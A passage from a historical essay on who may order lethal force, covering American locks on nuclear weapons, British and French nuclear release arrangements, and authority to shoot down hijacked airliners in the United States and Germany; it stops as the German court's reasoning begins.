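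Senator Henry Jackson objected that this was "proliferation" rather than dispersal. Gilpatric replied that the United States had already sold its allies the aircraft and missiles and could hardly refuse them the warheads, though he admitted this was "putting the cart before the horse". The members disliked being told of commitments they would feel obliged to honour, but they did not ask the administration to wait for the locks.

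### What Kennedy ordered, and what it cost

Kennedy still had to decide how many weapons to lock. In his memorandum of 29 May Wiesner described four things a lock might do, in rising order of difficulty:

- stop a single mentally disturbed person from using a weapon;
- satisfy the legal and political requirement for American control;
- prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle;
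- keep a weapon from working after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it.

Existing precautions gave some protection against a disturbed individual. Complete protection against seizure would require weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock, and engineers had not yet developed such weapons. Wiesner thought the available equipment would deter unauthorized use in a crisis, and he offered five programmes of increasing scope.

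| Weapons to be locked | Estimated completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs on allied alert aircraft | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| The above, plus weapons of American forces committed to NATO outside Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
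| The above, plus those of American forces in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

On 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, Kennedy chose the last and largest option. More than half the money would go on locks for weapons held by American forces. He also ordered urgent research into more advanced locks.

Wiesner proposed fitting bombs and longer-range missiles with an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Bombs that were hard to fit with this lock would have a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug until something better was available. The plugs for those bombs, nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles would be kept in safes designed to destroy their contents. Wiesner had nothing to propose for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to fire near the front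 line.

Work on the locks continued after September 1962, when some popular accounts say it was finished for $23 million. That figure is about right, but on 18 September Holifield was still discussing a request for $23.3 million to develop and produce the locks, according to a transcript from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). Even the smallest programme would not have been complete before June 1963. The document list on The President and the Bomb includes a March 1963 paper giving the project the highest national priority and a July 1964 letter about modifying the installation plan, written a month before the full programme was supposed to end.

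When Greece and Turkey came close to war in 1974, the defence secretary learned that many American tactical nuclear weapons in the region still had no locks. It took another two years to finish fitting them. In 1981 about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks, the kind Wiesner had recommended as a stopgap for certain bombs.

When the Cuban missile crisis began, four months after Kennedy's order, the Jupiters in Turkey were first in line for locks but did not yet have them. The Joint Chiefs had to tell the American commander there to destroy or disable the missiles if anyone tried to fire them without Kennedy's permission. On 25 October, with war seeming close, Kennedy also increased readiness by withdrawing part of an earlier restriction on loading nuclear weapons aboard NATO's alert aircraft, although the locks meant to make this safe had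 not arrived. Censors have removed the details from the Department of Defense history, but he was probably allowing the more powerful two-stage bombs that he had kept off those aircraft in April.

### Allies or American commanders?

The September 1962 hearing suggests that the committee wanted to prevent the seizure of American weapons in allied countries, rather than to keep American generals from starting a nuclear war. The witness was General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who was about to take command of NATO's forces in Europe. Holifield told him that the group had found only "token custody" on the American side, in countries where the government might be unstable or infiltrated by communists. Agnew had suggested an electronic lock, with Americans holding the master control, in case someone seized the weapons in a "Colonel's Revolt". Holifield worried most about France,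 where President de Gaulle had just survived an assassination attempt.

But the executive branch had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated". Holifield saw no need for locks on weapons aboard American ships, or on others entirely under American control, and feared that the locks might cause delay. He said he wanted protection against spies and saboteurs and was not asking for a "fail safe type of thing".

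Lemnitzer agreed. He accepted locks where foreigners might get hold of a weapon, but he doubted that weapons strictly in American custody needed them. He expected communications in a nuclear war to be "tenuous", and he did not want American troops to find their weapons useless because an explosion had destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. He warned that "we can be disarmed, in effect," by a device introduced in a hurry. Holifield said he was glad to hear it. He recalled that at one base the visitors had found officers relying on local commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

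Two pieces of evidence point the other way. The Department of Defense history lists among the committee's recommendations a permissive action link on "all weapons in NATO Europe", which would include those of American units. But that list is a 1978 summary and probably doesn't use the report's own wording, because the devices did not yet have that name when the committee wrote its report. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reposts the National Security Archive's summaries of declassified documents, describes advice, apparently from the committee, to move weapons back from the front so that commanders being overrun by a stronger conventional force would not decide by themselves to fire them. This could apply to American commanders, but the proposed remedy was to move the weapons, even though a lock would have addressed the same danger more directly.

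The committee was therefore concerned mainly with allied custody. It cared about unauthorized use by anyone, but did not think the danger from American officers justified locks on weapons that only Americans could reach. Kennedy and Wiesner thought it did, at least in Europe, so the executive branch went further in restraining its own forces than the legislators who had started the argument.

The committee also kept the matter from everyone else. Holifield assured Lemnitzer that it had released nothing to the press. Yet later in the transcript from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), he admitted that most of Congress believed the executive was obeying the custody law, when the law was "being avoided and evaded". He said the committee would not be keeping faith with its colleagues if it went along with this, and suggested changing the law instead. The eighteen legislators could influence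 a secret policy because they knew about it, but secrecy kept them from telling the other members they were acting for.

### Eight zeros

The Minuteman missile entered service in 1962 in underground silos in the American interior. Pairs of air force officers operated it from underground launch control centres, with no allied soldiers nearby. According to *Permissive link for Minuteman* (Rizzuto and Kelly, 2018), the Pentagon put off deciding in August 1963 whether to fit the missile with permissive action links until it had studied a feasibility report.

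The control centres eventually had a panel for unlocking, or "enabling", the missiles with an eight-digit code. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, later claimed that until 1977 the code was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. The air force denied this in a document it prepared for Congress, which *Foreign Policy* magazine published in 2014. The air force wrote that such a code had "never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman.

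Blair (2015) replied by citing the air force's own technical manuals. A manual in force in June 1973 shows the panel with its eight thumbwheels at zero, and crews were to leave them there "under normal conditions". The launch checklist in the same manual had no step for entering a code, although that phrase might suggest that crews would enter a different number in a war. At step five, a crew member turned a switch 45 degrees to "enable", and the panel supplied whatever number was already on its wheels. Blair added that he and thousands of other former crew members could confirm that the wheels stayed at zero throughout the firing procedure.

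In the manual of March 1978, the normal setting had changed to a row of P7s, and a new step, 16A, required the crew to enter an unlock code before turning the switch. The code would now arrive with the launch order. Blair accused the air force of showing Congress the newer panel and implying that its procedure had applied throughout the 1970s.

His strongest evidence is Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which says the command wanted to end each centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre. This shows that the crew had the code in the room with them, so it could not have stopped them from launching, whatever its digits were. The history doesn't establish what the digits were. But even if the sentence about eight zeros was true in some sense, the air force had not told Congress the more important fact that there was no real lock until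 1977.

### Why sleeping crews needed real codes

The change came from Rivet Save, a programme meant to save on personnel by reducing the number of Minuteman crews. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so Strategic Air Command decided to let one officer sleep during a shift while the other stayed awake.

This conflicted with the two-man rule, which required two qualified people to watch each other whenever they were near nuclear weapons or their controls. Crews had been breaking the rule for years by taking naps, and Blair says that the air force had tolerated it. Once the air force officially allowed one officer to sleep, it could no longer count on the sleeper to stop the one who was awake, so it needed some other protection against that officer.

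According to Blair, Rivet Save created the first technical obstacle to a Minuteman launch without proper authorization. The air force removed the enabling code from the launch centre, then installed a new panel that would work only when the crew entered the code from an incoming launch order. An officer alone at the controls could still reach the switch but had no code to enter.

After Rivet Save, individual crews could no longer launch without a code from a higher headquarters. The change did not settle how high in the hierarchy that control should sit, and the code did not necessarily come from the president, since a commander acting under advance authority would have needed it too.

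Blair does not describe any congressional demand for the change, and his account gives reason to doubt that Congress would have known enough to make one. In 1962 the air force maintained that the Minuteman was perfectly safe, while its manual for crews warned that after one kind of malfunction "a single error" could begin a launch countdown. Recalibrating the missile would prevent this for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair wrote, the remaining idea was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope that it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened. The danger here was faulty equipment rather than a disobedient crew, but in both cases the air force told outsiders less than it told its missile crews.

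### The Navy's case against locks

Kennedy's 1962 programme included bombs on carriers in European waters, a kind of weapon Holifield thought should not have locks. The Navy mostly avoided the locks, and its weapons at sea had no permissive action links well into the 1980s. A few types, such as nuclear depth charges, had locks that the Navy used only on shore.

The Navy had a serious argument against locks on submarine missiles. No allied soldiers served aboard, and nobody was likely to capture a submarine on patrol. Radio contact with a submerged vessel was difficult even in peacetime. Above all, the submarines were supposed to survive a first strike and retaliate. With locks, an enemy that destroyed the few headquarters holding the codes could prevent the whole force from firing without finding a single submarine. Lemnitzer's warning about being disarmed applied more strongly to submarines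 than to artillery in Germany.

The Navy relied on people instead. Launching a missile required several officers with separate keys, an announcement to the whole vessel, and work by much of the crew at different stations. This kept a rogue officer from launching one alone, but it protected much less well against senior officers acting together, or against a convincing false order that an obedient crew would carry out.

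At the end of the Cold War, a review of the whole nuclear arsenal challenged the Navy's position. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney commissioned this "fail-safe and risk reduction" review with encouragement from Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. The review, led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, finished in 1992 and recommended that submarines, too, should need something from outside the vessel before they could launch. The Clinton administration adopted the idea in its 1994 Nuclear Posture Review and set a 1997 deadline for coded control on the Trident submarines.

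The Navy keeps a key that the crew needs to fire the missiles in a safe on the submarine, instead of putting a lock inside each warhead. The launch order now includes the combination to the safe. This is probably a weaker barrier than a lock inside a weapon, because a determined crew with enough time might break into the safe. But it does stop a captain and a few officers from launching quickly without the combination. As the Navy had feared, it also means that a submarine that never receives the combination cannot readily fire.

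By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and a sudden strike on Washington seemed much less likely than it had in 1962. The Navy agreed to depend on outside codes when doing so looked least dangerous, and nobody has had to test that arrangement in a war.

Congress ordered another fail-safe review in the defence authorization act for 2022. The act called for an independent study of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and of the systems for commanding them and warning of an attack. Computer intrusion, a minor concern in 1992, was an important reason for the study. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 confirmed that the study was under way, but the government has made public much more about the assignment than about the findings, so voters cannot tell whether the locks work or who holds the codes.

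### Why Europe came first

Cost explains very little about the order in which weapons got locks. Wiesner considered even the full European programme cheap, and the Minuteman crews got real codes because the air force wanted to save money.

The presence of allied soldiers explains more about why some weapons got locks later than others. It alarmed the committee and gave it a legal argument, since the law forbade foreign possession but did not cover an American crew misusing an American weapon. Holifield could accuse the Pentagon of evading a statute, but he had no similar charge to make about a Minuteman silo in Montana, and in 1962 he didn't want one.

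Outside inspection mattered because it made an abstract worry concrete, as when inspectors saw a sentry on a runway. The European tour and the Kirkpatrick review both brought in people from outside the service that operated the weapons, and locks followed. But inspectors find what they set out to look for. The congressional committee that toured Europe was trying to find out whether allies could take American weapons, and it came home believing that weapons under purely American control needed no locks.

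The loss of readiness explains the long delay on submarines better than the delay on Minuteman. A missile crew in a fixed underground centre was much easier to reach than a submerged submarine, and once the air force had its own reason to send codes with the launch order, it found a way. Its earlier objections may have been sincere, but the problems it raised could be solved.

The Minuteman case is also the most awkward for anyone who would rely on technical controls to enforce political decisions. A visiting legislator could have seen the panel with its eight wheels and concluded that the missiles were locked. The legislator would have had to read the launch checklist and ask where the code came from to learn that they were not.

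## Nuclear release in Britain and France

Britain also authorised the head of Bomber Command to order nuclear retaliation without asking the government. Bomber Command was the branch of the Royal Air Force that provided Britain's main nuclear force until submarines took over at the end of the 1960s. The historians Stephen Twigge and Len Scott first documented this delegation from the archives in *Learning to love the bomb* (1999), a year after the National Security Archive published its first proof that the United States had delegated such authority.

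### Bomber Command's last resort

*The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), a post on the pseudonymous British defence blog Thin Pinstriped Line, quotes the authority to retaliate from a 1960s government file but gives no reference for the file. Ministers had approved a procedure in case a nuclear attack hit Britain before anyone had authorised retaliation. "In the last resort", the head of Bomber Command could order, "under his own responsibility, nuclear retaliation by all means at his disposal".

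It isn't clear exactly when ministers approved the delegation. An Air Ministry file in The National Archives, *Authority for initial nuclear operations*, dates from 1959, which suggests that officials had taken up the question by then. Twigge and Scott's history, which ends in 1964, includes the delegation, so it existed by that year.

The authority remained after Strike Command replaced Bomber Command. According to a 1980s briefing written for a possible successor to Margaret Thatcher, the head of Strike Command could act in a "single defined circumstance": nuclear weapons had "actually burst in this country", and he had failed to get political authority through the established channels. In *The Finger on the Button*, a comparison of nine nuclear-armed states, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) trace this authority to a June 1983 paper by Robert Armstrong, the cabinet secretary. The government has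 not released The National Archives' file *C-in-C Directives CIWG STC*, which covers 1990 to 1994 and concerns a "supplementary nuclear directive" for the same commander.

These conditions were narrower than Eisenhower's. A British commander could not respond to a conventional attack and had to wait for an explosion on British soil, which is far better evidence of an attack than a dead telephone line. But after such an explosion, the phrase "all means at his disposal" set no limit on the scale of his response.

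The 1980s briefing justified the exception on the grounds that bombers are safe only in the air and can't stay there long. In the 1960s the RAF estimated that its V-bombers, the jets built to carry British nuclear weapons, needed 90 seconds to get airborne and three minutes to get clear of their airfields. Crews would then fly no further than a "go line" unless they received another signal. The force could therefore take off without committing anyone to nuclear war, but limited fuel meant that a decision would have to follow soon.

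Missiles made the problem worse because officials in the early 1960s expected only a few minutes' warning of them, compared with about an hour for a bomber raid. Richards, in *Time Is No Longer Our Ally*, found that by the end of 1962 the RAF normally kept 14 bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes. A surprise missile attack would probably have destroyed even those. The delegation was therefore useful mainly in a crisis, when crews were already waiting in their cockpits.

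British ministers were much less willing to delegate to Americans. In 1955 NATO's supreme commander in Europe, the American general Alfred Gruenther, asked allied governments to let him begin certain war preparations automatically once he had declared a warning period. According to Richards, the British Cabinet refused to commit itself, although the request did not involve firing any weapon. In 1962, according to Thin Pinstriped Line, the minister of defence asked NATO's supreme commanders for Europe and the Atlantic to promise not to order British officers to use nuclear weapons until they were satisfied that the British government agreed. Neither replied. Both were American officers who held Eisenhower's secret authority. British officials also noted that they had "no official information" on how the Americans would authorise launching the Thor missiles in eastern England, for which Britain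 held one of the two keys.

### The prime minister's deputies

Before British planners reached the last resort, they tried to make sure that a politician would be available. In 1961 the cabinet secretary, Norman Brook, wrote to Admiral Mountbatten, the chief of the defence staff, that nobody had settled basic matters such as where the prime minister would be when an attack came. A working group concluded that he would stay in Whitehall until he had authorised retaliation. It also recommended appointing at least two "nuclear deputies", ministers who could give the order if he was out of reach. In a crisis one of them could wait at Bomber Command's headquarters at High Wycombe, west of London. Officials also made sure the prime minister's driver carried enough coins to call from the Automobile Association's roadside telephones in the least likely case, a surprise attack while the prime minister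 was on the road.

By the 1980s there were several layers, which Thin Pinstriped Line reconstructs from briefings to the prime minister.

| Situation | Who could order retaliation |
|---|---|
| Normal circumstances | The prime minister, from the Cabinet Office briefing room |
| The prime minister is unavoidably absent | The first deputy, in Whitehall |
| Nobody can contact the prime minister or the first deputy | The second deputy, at the fleet's headquarters in Northwood |
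| The prime minister and both deputies are dead | For submarines, the senior surviving minister, who would lead one of several dispersed groups of ministers and officials |
| Nuclear weapons have exploded in Britain and the RAF cannot obtain political authority | For RAF aircraft, the head of Strike Command |
| No organised government survives | For submarines, each captain, following a letter from the prime minister |

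The system of deputies kept the decision with elected politicians for longer than the American instructions did, but the prime minister chose the deputies in secret. Lewis and Tertrais report that during the Cold War the deputies included foreign, defence and home secretaries. The ministers who would have led the dispersed groups did not know in peacetime that they were on the list. The government suspended the system after the Cold War and revived it in 2001.

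Britain has no legal line of succession to the prime minister, so Parliament has had no part in deciding who would inherit the power to authorise nuclear release. In 2017 a member of the House of Commons introduced a bill to create a line of succession, beginning with the deputy prime minister, the home secretary and the defence secretary. By January 2019 the bill still had no date for its second reading, when the Commons first debates a bill.

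### Bomber Command in the Cuban missile crisis

The missile crisis of 1962 tested how closely a prime minister could control the force short of war. At 11 a.m. on 27 October Harold Macmillan told the chief of the air staff, Thomas Pike, that he wanted no overt preparations and did not want Bomber Command alerted, but that it should be ready to take the appropriate steps. Two hours later its head, Air Marshal Kenneth Cross, ordered a precautionary alert that put the whole V-bomber force at fifteen minutes' readiness. Later that afternoon crews moved to "cockpit readiness", from which they could take off within five minutes of an order to start engines.

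Cross's deputy for operations, Stewart Menaul, later wrote that Cross had raised readiness himself under cover of a training exercise. Richards checked this against the command's records. The exercise had taken place the month before, and the records show no increase in readiness until after Macmillan had spoken to Pike. In *Bomber Command and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Scott judges that Cross's alert was within his authority and consistent with the prime minister's wishes. But he considers cockpit readiness "more problematic" and finds it unclear how much Macmillan knew about it.

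No one came close to using the delegated authority to fire. But Macmillan had told NATO's commander that week that mobilisation had sometimes caused wars, and a Soviet observer could have seen bomber crews sitting in their cockpits as preparation for war. Macmillan's instruction to be ready without being on alert left an air marshal to decide how far the preparations should go.

### A bicycle key for the WE.177

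Little prevented someone with access to a British nuclear bomb from arming it. The WE.177, a free-fall bomb for the RAF and the Royal Navy, entered service in 1966, according to the Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom*. In November 2007 the BBC programme *Newsnight* examined a training version with the help of Brian Burnell, a former designer of bomb casings. *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod* (Schneier, 2007) reproduced the main findings. The panel over the controls was held by two screws that could be turned with a coin or a thumbnail. Behind it were dials, turned with an Allen key, for settings such as the size of the explosion and whether the bomb would go off in the air or on the ground. A person could arm the bomb, without a code or a second key, by putting a key of the type used for bicycle locks into a switch and turning it 90 degrees.

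Schneier, a security researcher, pointed out that most of the protection was procedural. Guards and rules could still require two people to be present, but the bomb had no mechanism to enforce this. The RAF kept these bombs at its bases until 1998.

According to World Socialist Web Site (2007), the chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, proposed better controls to the defence secretary, Denis Healey, in 1966. *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, a copy of the BBC's report, quotes Zuckerman's view that the government needed to be certain its weapons were under "some form of 'ironclad' control". The Navy replied that it would be "invidious to suggest" that its officers might defy clear orders in difficult circumstances. Neither service installed permissive action links.

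The Thor missiles had a second key only because their warheads were American. No foreign government could insist on a second key for weapons that Britain owned outright, and the Navy could treat the idea of a lock as an insult.

In 2007 the defence ministry argued, more practically, that launching a submarine's missiles required so many people to act together that coded locks were "not relevant". According to Lewis and Tertrais, two officers on board authenticate the prime minister's order, then the captain and the executive officer open a safe that holds the codes and the firing trigger. The codes are therefore already on the submarine. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) contrasted this with the United States, Russia and France, where military officers need a code from the national leader.

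As on American submarines, the number of people involved does not protect against a convincing false order. But the US Navy's fear that the loss of a few headquarters would leave its submarines unable to fire applied even more strongly to Britain. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol, and a single attack on the London area could destroy the government, the defence ministry and the fleet's headquarters at Northwood.

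### Letters of last resort

The same fear explains the letters that British submarines carry. Each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the captains of the four missile submarines, and Forces News says each is kept in a safe inside another safe. Lewis and Tertrais date the practice to 1972. According to the briefing for Thatcher's possible successor, a captain would open a first envelope if there were signs of a nuclear attack on Britain or if all naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours. It contained instructions from the commander of the fleet on when to open a second envelope, which held the prime minister's orders.

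A retired nuclear planner told the historian Peter Hennessy of four possible orders, which Arms Control Wonk (2007) repeated: join the American forces, sail to Australia, destroy the attacker's capital, or "use your own judgement". Forces News and Lewis and Tertrais also list an order not to retaliate. In 2026, as Andy Burnham took over from Keir Starmer, the defence ministry said in response to a freedom of information request that it held no documents on the options, according to tompashby's *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*.

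How much authority a letter delegates depends on what the prime minister wrote. A captain told to use his own judgement has complete discretion over whether to kill perhaps millions of people on behalf of a state that may no longer exist, while one ordered to retaliate has only to establish that the government is gone. This distinction may not hold in practice. Arms Control Wonk reports that senior naval figures thought a captain might well use his own judgement even after reading an order to retaliate.

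The letters can still deter an enemy even though the public has known about them for years. An enemy who knows that they exist, but not what they contain, can't count on escaping retaliation. Staff burn a departing prime minister's letters, so even historians will never learn what most of them contained.

### What Parliament heard

The government was much less open about Bomber Command. According to *Nuclear warfare* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the Conservative MP Julian Critchley asked what plans the prime minister had to delegate authority to trigger the deterrent after a Soviet first strike. The prime minister replied that it "would not be in the national interest to give details".

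This was more honest than President Johnson's 1964 speech in Seattle because it denied nothing, but it left Parliament with nothing to debate. Very few ministers dealt with the subject. The minutes of a March 1983 meeting of a Cabinet committee on nuclear policy, in the UK Cabinet's *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983), list only Thatcher and three others. Much of the record is still closed. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Defence* (2010) notes that officials have withheld the minutes on release procedures that Thatcher sent to three senior ministers in 1979. They have also retained a whole file on the subject from 1982–83.

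Parliament had some effect on the control of American weapons. The British and American governments had long agreed that using American bombers based in Britain in an emergency would be a joint decision. When the United States prepared to station cruise missiles in Britain in 1983, some politicians feared that Washington might launch them without British consent and demanded a physical second key. Thatcher refused the key but gave an unusually explicit assurance that no nuclear weapon would leave British territory without the prime minister's agreement. Hansard (1983) records part of that assurance.

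British politicians thus pressed for control over American officers without knowing about the authority a British air marshal held. Like the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1962, they worried more about an ally's officers than about their own.

### France

France made public early on who could order nuclear use. A decree of January 1964 on the strategic air forces, the first French nuclear bombers, required their commander to act on an order from the president. The Defence Code, as revised in 2009, makes the chief of the defence staff responsible for ensuring that the forces carry out the president's order. Both texts rest on Article 15 of the constitution, which makes the president head of the armed forces. Nothing obliges the president to consult anyone. War on the Rocks contrasts this with parliamentary systems such as Britain's, where people expect the prime minister to decide with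 colleagues even if the law does not require it.

According to Lewis and Tertrais, France adopted direct presidential elections in 1962 partly because of the belief that someone with the power to order a nuclear strike needed a mandate from the voters. Neither Britain nor the United States changed its elections for this reason. The French reform made the president answerable to voters for holding this power but gave parliament no say over its use.

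France also checks its forces more elaborately than Britain does. The head of the president's personal military staff reportedly confirms the order with his own code. A "security chain" then verifies the order separately from the officers who carry it out. This chain usually includes a special unit of the gendarmerie, a military police force, which reports to the defence minister's office. The system is meant to ensure that a legitimate order can always get through and that the forces do exactly what it requires.

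It is less clear who would decide if the president were dead. Under the constitution, the president of the Senate takes over until an election, and the government, acting collectively, is next in line. But there are also secret emergency procedures. In the 1960s, under Charles de Gaulle, the order of succession was public and delegated the decision to politicians, first the prime minister and then the defence minister. Each president may also name a "last resort" authority, whose identity is secret. Lewis and Tertrais describe no standing authority for a French commander like the one Bomber Command held, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because they can't describe the terms of the last-resort arrangement.

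France has at least tried to reduce its need for such an authority by protecting its communications. If the normal networks failed, vehicles dispersed around the country would raise antennas on balloons to transmit the president's order. Britain's letters are meant for a situation in which no order will arrive.

### Do small forces need to delegate more?

A small nuclear force close to its enemy seems to have a stronger case for delegation than a large, distant one. The United States could lose many bases and still retaliate. Britain had ten main bomber bases, which Soviet missiles could reach within a few minutes, and its political and military headquarters were close together. Richards cites the American strategist Bernard Brodie, who argued in 1959 that deterrence depends on how much of a force the enemy expects to survive a surprise attack. If killing the prime minister could stop every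 British bomber from retaliating, the Soviet Union had a reason to try it.

But the largest nuclear power delegated at least as early as Britain and on much looser terms, so size can't be the main explanation. British practice points to the vulnerability of the weapons instead. According to the 1980s briefing, the "invulnerability of Polaris submarines" made it unnecessary to give the commander of the fleet the authority that the head of Strike Command had. There were fewer submarines than Strike Command aircraft, yet the fleet commander received less authority because his weapons could survive until a minister emerged from a bunker.

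This reasoning also raises a doubt about the authority delegated to the RAF. Once submarines could guarantee retaliation, losing the bombers on the ground would have been a military setback, but it would not have left Britain unable to respond. The strongest justification for the delegation had gone, yet it remained in force long afterwards, into the 1980s.

In June 2025 the British government announced that it would return nuclear weapons to the RAF by buying twelve F-35A aircraft to carry American B61-12 bombs. These aircraft will be as exposed on the ground as the V-bombers were, but no British commander will be able to release the bombs on their own responsibility. According to Policy Exchange's *Resolution Tempered With Restraint*, the weapons will stay in American custody until the US president authorises their release.

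## Shooting down hijacked airliners: the United States and Germany

A government that shoots down a hijacked airliner kills passengers it is supposed to protect, and it may have only minutes to decide. American leaders had to improvise on 11 September 2001, and afterwards gave two air force generals the authority to order a shootdown. In 2005 Germany's parliament passed a public law that gave a similar power to the defence minister alone. The Federal Constitutional Court struck that power down a year later.

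### What happened to the order on 11 September

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs jointly with Canada, was responsible for stopping an attack from the air. Its forces had shrunk since the Cold War. At a hearing of the 9/11 Commission (2004), investigators said that on September 11, 2001, only seven American sites had fighters on alert, with two aircraft at each. All the hijacked airliners were in NORAD's northeast sector, which could call on two of those sites.

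NORAD's commander may already have had formal authority to order an airliner shot down. According to a declassified memorandum in the US National Archives, he could declare a force "hostile" in peacetime and order an engagement, and that force could be civilian. But officers understood that an order to destroy an airliner had to come from the president or the defence secretary.

The 9/11 Commission, an inquiry that Congress and President George W. Bush set up in 2002, traced the shootdown order that Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney gave. Cheney reached the conference room of the White House shelter at about 9:58 a.m., twenty minutes after the third hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon. He recalled telephoning Bush, who was aboard Air Force One, because pilots patrolling over Washington would need to know whether they could shoot at an aircraft that refused to turn away. Both men said Bush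 agreed that they could. The commission believed the call took place by about 10:15 but found no record of it, even in the notes of people sitting near Cheney.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | The Secret Service warns the shelter of an aircraft heading for Washington, presumably United 93 |
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes in Pennsylvania, 125 miles from Washington, after its passengers fight the hijackers |
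| Shortly after 10:10 | An officer in the northeast sector tells the fighters over Washington that they have "negative clearance to shoot" |
| 10:10–10:15 | A military aide reports the aircraft 80 miles away, and Cheney authorises fighters to engage it |
| 10:12–10:18 | The aide reports it 60 miles away, and Cheney repeats the authorization |
| 10:14–10:19 | An officer at the White House relays the authorization to the Pentagon's command centre |
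| 10:18–10:20 | Cheney telephones Bush, who confirms it |
| 10:31 | General Larry Arnold of NORAD has his staff send the order out by instant message |
| 10:39 | Cheney assures the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that the pilots have it |

United 93 had crashed at least seven minutes before Cheney first gave the order, but the Secret Service was relying on projections of its path. Cheney had no place in the military chain of command, which normally runs from the president through the defence secretary. Joshua Bolten, a White House aide who had heard no earlier discussion with Bush, suggested the confirming call at 10:18.

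The northeast sector's headquarters in Rome, New York, received the order but did not pass it to the pilots. The sector's commander told the commission that he did not pass it on because he was unaware of its ramifications. Two of his officers held it back because they weren't sure how the pilots would, or should, proceed. The only instruction the pilots received was to identify aircraft by "type and tail". Meanwhile, Cheney told Rumsfeld he understood that the pilots had "already taken a couple of aircraft out".

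Other pilots had far more freedom to shoot. At 10:42 fighters of the District of Columbia Air National Guard began taking off from Andrews Air Force Base with orders to fly "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot. Their commander had received his guidance by telephone from a Secret Service agent, who was relaying instructions that a colleague at the White House attributed to Cheney. Bush and Cheney told the commission that they had not known about these fighters, and the commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew about them that morning.

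A shootdown order that reached pilots faster could have killed the wrong people. At about 10:30, people in the shelter heard a report of another hijacked aircraft only five to ten miles away. Cheney again gave the order to "take out" the aircraft, which turned out to be a medical helicopter. Earlier that morning, controllers had reported that American 11 was flying towards Washington, although it had already hit the World Trade Center. They had also wrongly suspected that a Delta flight had been hijacked.

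NORAD officials maintained that they would have stopped United 93 if the passengers had not. The commission doubted this, because the flight would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, and the sector did not learn that it had permission to shoot until 10:31. The commission also thought it unlikely that NORAD's commanders would have ordered a shoot-down on their own, even if their rules allowed it.

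### Authority for two generals

Cheney disclosed the order on television within days. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said "our pilots were authorized to take them out" as a last resort. The public did not learn until the commission's investigation that the pilots under NORAD's command had never received that authority.

On 26 September General Ralph Eberhart, the head of NORAD, revealed in an interview that Bush had since changed the rules. Two air force generals could now order the destruction of an airliner that threatened an American city without first asking the president, as Schmitt (2001) reported in *Generals Given Power to Order Downing of Jets*. One of them was Arnold, who was responsible for the 48 contiguous states, according to The Independent's *USAF 'can shoot down hijacked planes'*. Fox News (2015) reported that the generals could act alone only if there was no time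 to consult the president, the defence secretary or other superiors. NORAD would not describe a case in which the generals might act alone, because that would reveal too much about its plans.

This was predelegation in the same field where Eisenhower had begun it. The Pentagon had tightened secrecy after General Partridge's disclosure in 1957, but this time Rumsfeld confirmed the story the next day. *Generals now able to down airplanes* (Indiana Daily Student, 2001) reports that he hoped to reassure travellers that there were "a lot of safeguards in place" and said he had written the new rules of engagement with General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The exact conditions stayed secret, much as Bundy had proposed in 1964.

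The new authority addressed only part of what had gone wrong. One witness said Cheney decided in about the time a batter takes to swing, so hesitation at the top had not been the problem. The order then took between 16 and 21 minutes to reach the northeast sector, and a general who could decide for himself would have saved most of that time. But he would still have needed to know about the hijacking, and the sector had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacked aircraft and none of the other three. Delegating to a general also does not guarantee that the officers below him will pass on an order to kill civilians.

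Congress contributed mainly through the 9/11 Commission's inquiry. In May 2003, NORAD officials told the commission that they had learned of the United 93 hijacking at 9:16, which would have given the military 47 minutes to respond. The commission corrected this testimony, finding that the flight was still proceeding normally at that time. This was valuable oversight after the event, but Congress does not appear to have written conditions for shooting down an airliner into law. The rules remained orders from the executive to the armed forces, so passengers who objected had no published text to challenge in court.

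### Germany writes the power into law

On 5 January 2003 an armed man seized a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The authorities evacuated the city centre and sent up two fighter jets. After about half an hour they realised that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed once they had met his demand for a telephone call.

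That incident and the American attacks led to the Aviation Security Act of January 2005. Under the act, the air force first had to observe the aircraft and try to warn and redirect it. If that failed, it could force the aircraft off course, make it land, threaten to shoot, or fire warning shots. Section 14(3) allowed it to shoot the aircraft down if the circumstances indicated that someone meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to prevent this. Only the defence minister, or the cabinet member standing in for the minister, could give that order.

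Germany's grant of authority was narrower than the American one. It kept the decision with a politician, and its conditions were public. Six people who often flew brought a constitutional complaint. The court agreed to hear it without waiting for a hijacking, because it considered it unreasonable to make them hold off until they became victims.

### Why the court rejected it

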